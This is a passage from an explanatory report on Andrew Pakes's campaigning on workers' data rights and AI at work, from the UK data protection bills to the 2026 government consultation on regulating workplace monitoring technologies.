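Pakes also wanted to change the law, which the ICO could only explain. In December 2020 he called for a right to disconnect, citing a report by the insurer Aviva in which more than half of workers said they never fully switched off from work. He hoped the government would include the right in an Employment Bill it had promised for 2021, but the Bill did not appear.

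In January 2023 he backed a proposed "AI Accountability Act", which Prospect supported alongside the Institute for the Future of Work. He did not set out what the Act would contain, but his principle was that employers should have to consult workers about the risks of digital technology, as they already did on health and safety. He and the TUC also wanted workers to have new data rights from their first day in a job.

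### The Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill

The Conservative government was moving in the other direction. On 8 March 2023 it introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, a revised version of a bill it had published the previous summer and then withdrawn. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state responsible, said the Bill would create a data regime "tailor-made for our needs" after Brexit, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill: progress of the Bill* (Woodhouse, 2023). She said it would also reduce the burdens on businesses and researchers and add £4.7 billion to the economy over ten years.

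Julia Lopez, the minister who opened the Commons debate in April, argued that the inherited European rules were inflexible and treated every organisation alike. She wanted rules that depended more on the level of risk and left more room for innovation, so that a small firm would not have to produce the same paperwork as a company whose business depended on personal data. Ministers also expected the Bill to increase confidence in AI and believed data could continue to flow freely from the European Union.

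The £4.7 billion estimate was for the whole Bill, which also covered digital identity checks and schemes for sharing customer data. It was not an estimate of what employers would save from shorter assessments of workplace software.

In its briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, the TUC described the three changes in the Bill that mattered most to unions and urged MPs to oppose them.

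The first replaced the DPIA with a simpler assessment. Employers would still have had to assess high-risk processing, but the Bill removed much of the prescribed procedure, including the duty to seek the views of workers or their representatives where appropriate.

The Bill would also have relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. Existing law prohibited them unless they were necessary for a contract, the person had consented, or another law allowed them. The Bill would have generally allowed them, subject to safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records.

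Finally, an organisation would have been able to refuse a subject access request that was "vexatious or excessive", whereas the existing test was "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The TUC feared that the new wording would give employers much more freedom to refuse reasonable requests.

### Pakes's evidence of 10 May 2023

Pakes and Mary Towers, an employment rights policy officer at the TUC, gave evidence together to the committee of MPs examining the Bill. The committee included Paul Bristow, then the Conservative MP for Peterborough, where Pakes was already Labour's candidate.

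Pakes said he would have preferred to address the subject in an employment Bill, but that "this is the legislation we have". He wanted it at least to keep the existing checks, and perhaps to strengthen them. He objected mainly to the change to data protection impact assessments. He argued that software that could influence hiring, promotion or discipline was plainly high risk because it affected a person's standing at work and their contract, and that weaker assessments could therefore open a "back door" to questionable surveillance products.

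The argument about high risk did not directly address the Bill's changes, because if Pakes was right about the risk, employers would still have had to assess the software under the new rules. Workers stood to lose the chance to be heard during the assessment. His objection to that was sound, though he overstated how strong the existing duty was.

He also told the committee that nearly all of Britain's major competitors, including the United States, were choosing to scrutinise AI and automated decisions more closely. He gave no examples of their laws, which made the comparison hard for MPs to judge.

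Sir John Whittingdale, the minister in charge of the Bill in committee, asked the two witnesses whether they would accept that the legislation would benefit their members overall, through growth and new jobs, "if we get this right". Pakes replied that the phrase was "doing a lot of heavy lifting", but he agreed that this should be the goal and quoted a saying from the Swedish unions that workers should fear the old machines, not the new ones. He then gave two examples of the harm people suffer when legislators get the balance wrong: the Post Office, where faulty accounting software had led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers, and the 2020 A-level results, where an algorithm had marked down many pupils' grades.

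Damian Collins, a Conservative backbencher, asked Pakes whether any of this was new. Collins said employers had carried out time-and-motion studies in factories in the 1960s, and asked whether the concern was simply that they should be open about the data they gathered. Pakes called openness "the first base" and said the technology was changing very quickly. He could have added that a factory worker in the 1960s could see the man with the stopwatch and knew when he had gone home, whereas software can record everyone all day without their noticing. Pakes had made a similar point that January, when he wrote that digital harms were harder to detect than physical ones. He then told the committee that he accepted performance monitoring on agreed criteria, and gave the example of GPS tracking for people who work alone.

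Collins also asked about delivery apps that might favour workers who were always logged on, even when they were waiting unpaid. Pakes agreed that such apps lacked transparency, but left the detail to Towers.

Onwurah, who had campaigned with Prospect, asked whether the Bill should ensure that workers could freely consent to the sharing of their data. Pakes said the standard should be higher at work than in an online shop, because a shopper can choose freely, whereas an employee has a contract to protect. He wanted employers to tell workers about the data and then negotiate over its use.

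Towers made a broader case for collective rights. She wanted unions to be able to represent workers as a group under data protection law. She also wanted workers to have the same right to data about themselves as their employers had, so that they could pool it to look for unequal pay or discrimination. She defended repeated subject access requests because a worker may learn from one answer what to ask for next. But she admitted that the TUC's member unions had told her very few employers knew about the obligation to consult, which weakened the unions' case for DPIAs as they stood.

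Pakes and the government both wanted employers to adopt new technology, and Pakes told the committee that he did not want to restrict managers' "legitimate right" to manage. They disagreed about whether the duties in data protection law were an obstacle. Ministers regarded much of the procedure as an unnecessary burden on firms, while Pakes thought it gave employers a reason to find out what a product did and to consult the people who would have to work with it. Neither side produced evidence on this, such as figures for what DPIAs cost employers or how often consultation had improved a system.

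The evidence did not change the Bill's course. Labour's amendments in committee all failed, several by nine votes to six. The Bill passed the Commons on 29 November 2023 and went to the House of Lords in December. It was still there when Rishi Sunak called a general election for 4 July 2024, and it fell when Parliament closed for the campaign. Some of its proposals returned under Labour in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

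## Pakes in Parliament and the law since 2024

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a promise close to what Pakes had wanted at Prospect. Under the promise, employers that proposed to introduce surveillance technology would "at a minimum" have to consult and negotiate with unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union. The TUC's *Make Work Pay* quotes the promise in full, in response to a 2026 consultation in which the government asked whether it needed to make new rules at all. Pakes seems to have said nothing about the promise in the House of Commons.

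### Pakes's record as an MP

On 13 January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, answered MPs' questions about the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and adopting AI. Pakes praised Kyle's "vision and leadership" and called the plans exciting, according to the debates republished by Parallel Parliament. He said places like Peterborough could be central to the "silicon fens", the technology cluster around Cambridge, "if we get this right". He asked how Kyle's department was assessing the shortage of AI skills and how growth would reach every part of the country. Kyle replied that he would work with the education secretary on skills.

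Neither man mentioned monitoring or consulting workers. In 2023, Pakes had told a Conservative minister that the minister's words "if we get this right" were "doing a lot of heavy lifting".

Parallel Parliament lists two more exchanges between Pakes and technology ministers up to late October 2025. In May, when American tariffs threatened the film industry, he asked the minister to reassure freelance film workers and called Prospect's Bectu sector their "fearless champion". In October he welcomed a consultation on digital identity. He had visited Tallinn and said the Estonian system had civil liberties built in, and he asked the minister to make "control and data use" a real part of the consultation. This exchange came closest to his earlier work on workers' data, but it concerned data the state holds on citizens rather than data employers hold on staff.

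He has often spoken on other subjects. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Pakes* counts 344 contributions by mid-2026, including committee questions and interventions of a few words. Westminster Brief's *Andrew Pakes* lists 25 debates and question sessions in which he spoke between 18 June and 11 November 2025, on subjects from leasehold charges to Bronze Age heritage. Apart from the one on digital identity, none has a title that mentions AI, data or employment rights. He may have raised these subjects in passing, in written questions or in private.

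Pakes (2026) did not mention AI, monitoring or unions in his speech of 14 May 2026, although the debate was about work. He spoke about apprenticeships, youth unemployment, further education and green industry, and told MPs that the move to a green economy would directly affect the jobs of a third of workers in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough.

As a member of the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, Pakes questioned Thames Water in July 2025 about a plan to pay senior staff up to three times their salary to stay. He asked whether customers would consider the top 21 executives critical to the company, or the person who turned up to fix a leak.

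By November 2025 he was a parliamentary private secretary at the environment department, according to the UK government's *Parliamentary Private Secretaries* (2025). Holders of this post are unpaid aides to ministers and must normally vote and argue in line with the government, according to *Ipswich MP among PPSs staying on as roles get bigger remit*. His votes while in the post are therefore poor evidence of his own views. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) does not list him among the ministers and whips Andy Burnham appointed on becoming prime minister in July 2026, but it does not cover parliamentary private secretaries.

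At Prospect, Pakes concentrated on what employers do with data and on bargaining over it. Computer Weekly identified bargaining over data as the particular emphasis of the guide Prospect published in 2021. Neither topic appears in the debates described above. Skills had a smaller place in the guide but are now central to what he says about technology. His attention to growth and to investment in Peterborough is new. Some change was inevitable, because an MP covers far more subjects than a union's research director.

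Pakes has continued to support new technology and has kept his ties to Prospect. In June 2025 he began a speech on the gas grid by declaring that he was a former deputy general secretary of Prospect and a member of another union, the GMB. That September he asked the energy minister to meet Prospect representatives about the resilience of the electricity network.

### Prospect's AI work after Pakes

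Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, now speaks for the union on AI at national level. In January 2026 the government appointed him to a panel advising its new AI and the Future of Work Unit. The unit studies how AI affects the economy and jobs, and advises on when new policies are needed. Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026) names among the other panel members the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, Naomi Weir of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), an employers' body, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work, Prospect's former partner.

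Clancy said workers could benefit from AI if the government and employers prepared them for the change and gave them "a real voice". He also warned that cutting junior and graduate jobs now could leave the country short of experienced specialists later. Pakes had mostly warned about employers using data to judge their existing staff, whereas Clancy also worried that employers would stop hiring.

The panel can only advise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the unit, merged into the business department that July, according to Times Higher Education's *Jacqui Smith retains skills minister role in Burnham government*. This put AI policy and employment rights in the same department, which might help a union that wants ministers to treat them together.

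### Pakes's demands and the law in late 2026

Pakes's main request to MPs in 2023 was to keep data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The Conservatives had planned to replace them, but Labour left that plan out of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The UK government's consultation document *Make Work Pay* (2026) confirms that employers must still carry out a DPIA for intrusive or high-risk monitoring.

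The duty to involve workers in a DPIA is as uncertain as before. The government lists "consulting workers where appropriate" among practices that are "not mandatory" but "strongly encouraged", though it adds that some may be legally required in particular circumstances. This understates Article 35(9) of the UK GDPR, which requires employers to seek workers' views where appropriate. Few employers know about the duty, which is unsurprising if ministers describe it this loosely.

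The 2025 Act changed the law on solely automated decisions much as the Conservatives had proposed, from a general ban with exceptions to general permission with safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

Suppose software dismisses a courier because his ratings have fallen. He can ask for a person to look at the case, but the company need not involve anyone until he does. Human review therefore remains mainly as a remedy after the decision, and it helps only people who know to ask for it. The safeguards also apply if a manager approves whatever the software recommends. The government says a system meant to support managers can count as solely automated if their oversight is "token or not exercised in good faith".

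Pakes also wanted a general duty to consult workers about monitoring, which Britain still lacks. The government accepts that existing duties to consult, such as the one on health and safety, do not generally cover the routine adoption of workplace technology.

Labour's main employment law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, did not fill this gap. The Act is taking effect in stages up to 2027 and covers matters such as zero-hours contracts, sick pay, unfair dismissal and union rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Workplace surveillance technologies* that reform of workplace surveillance is "not part of" the Act. The Act could still help Prospect indirectly by giving unions better access to workplaces, because a union has to recruit members before it can bargain.

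The Act does not include a right to disconnect either. Parliament has not passed an AI Accountability Act. Pakes had wanted such an Act to include a duty to consult, and one option in the 2026 consultation would create much of that duty.

### The 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring

The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. Kate Dearden, the minister for employment rights, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, launched it under the previous prime minister. Burnham, the next prime minister, kept both in government and promoted them.

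It covers digital tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers or to make decisions about them, with or without AI. Examples include GPS, keystroke logging, fatigue sensors and automated performance scores. New rules would apply in England, Wales and Scotland, but not Northern Ireland. Labour's promise referred to "surveillance technologies", but the ministers chose "workplace monitoring technologies" because the tools now do more than observe people.

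More importantly, the promised duty to consult has become one option among several. The government says it has no settled preference and that, if the evidence does not show a clear problem, "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome".

The two surveys the government compares cannot show that monitoring has become more common. The government compares a 2025 survey of managers, in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, with "1 in 5 employers" in the ICO's 2023 research. But the ICO polled adults rather than employers, and asked about many kinds of monitoring. The government admits that estimates run from 20% to 85% and that the true extent is unclear.

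The consultation proposes eight principles of good practice, several of which resemble what Prospect had taught its representatives. Employers should explain why they want a system, avoid "scope-creep" as new features appear, and review the system regularly with unions or staff. An employer interested in overall productivity should probably use anonymous or aggregated data, as Prospect had asked Microsoft to do in 2020. The three options differ in how strictly employers would have to follow these principles.

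Option A is a statutory code of practice, supported by guidance. Employment tribunals could take a breach of the code into account, although a breach would not in itself be unlawful. The government gives the example of an employer that introduces keystroke logging without explaining it and later relies on the data to dismiss someone. If the worker won an unfair dismissal claim and the tribunal found that the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could raise the compensation by up to 25%, or £3,000 on an award of £12,000. A worker who was monitored but kept her job would usually get nothing. Many gig workers would also gain little, because people without employee status cannot claim unfair dismissal.

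Option B comes closest to Labour's promise and to Pakes's position at Prospect. A new Act would require employers to consult and negotiate before introducing monitoring technology, "with a view to agreement", but they could still make the final decision without it. Workers could go to a tribunal if the employer skipped the process, and the remedy might be compensation rather than an order to remove the system. In the keystroke case, staff could act as soon as the logging began, without waiting for a dismissal.

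Ministers left open whether the duty would cover every system or only risky ones, and whether it would protect workers who are not employees. They also asked what should happen if representatives object. One possible answer was that the employer would need their agreement to proceed in specified high-risk cases. That would give British workers something like the veto that German works councils have over some technology, and would go well beyond the promise.

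The government's main practical objection to a duty to consult is that employers often introduce monitoring gradually, through pilots and software updates, while existing consultation law mostly deals with single events such as mass redundancies. An employer might not know when it had to consult, or might have to do so constantly. This is a real problem, and a standing committee like the one Prospect's members set up at BT would be one way to handle it. Small firms without a personnel department or a union would find this harder. The government also worries that long negotiations could delay useful technology, and a new Act would take longer to introduce than the alternatives.

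Option C, non-statutory guidance, would be the cheapest for employers and the easiest to update. It would create no new duties or remedies, and the government concedes that it might have little effect on the employers least interested in good practice. The ICO has had guidance on monitoring since 2023, so more guidance would have to offer something different, such as advice for particular industries or on employment law.

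### Responses from unions and employers

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) strongly supports a legal duty to consult, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). It would accept a statutory code only as a supplement and considers guidance alone inadequate. It wants employers to consult before deciding what to buy, and to hand over their DPIAs, equality assessments and details of any automated decisions. Prospect's guide had encouraged representatives to ask for much of this, but the CWU would make it compulsory.

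The CWU also wants workers to have "ownership interests" in data about them and a share of any productivity gains, for example through shorter hours. It accepts that monitoring can improve safety or prevent fraud but says employers mostly use it to intensify work. Pakes was less critical when he spoke to MPs in 2023, accepting performance monitoring on agreed criteria.

The TUC welcomed the consultation and argued that employers harm their own projects when they introduce monitoring without negotiation, because they lose workers' trust and expertise. It cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. This is probably the survey Pakes used that year. If so, his work is still part of the unions' case, though the evidence is six years old and covers one union's members.

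Neither the main employers' bodies nor Prospect appears to have published a response. The CWU expects business to oppose a legal duty. Lawyers who advise companies have been cautious. In *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026) asked whether the proposals would give businesses useful clarity or just add complexity. The law firm Littler called the consultation the first significant step towards Labour's commitments on surveillance and discriminatory algorithms, two years after the election.

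Outside the unions, the think tank IPPR has called for a similar law. In *Strike while AI is hot*, it argues that ministers should require employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with staff about it. It also supports putting workers on company boards and a British form of co-determination, which Prospect had called for in 2021.

There is no public sign that Pakes took part in the consultation. At the end of October, the CWU said the government had not yet indicated which approach it preferred. *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) reported that ministers were still considering the future of workplace monitoring on 3 December.
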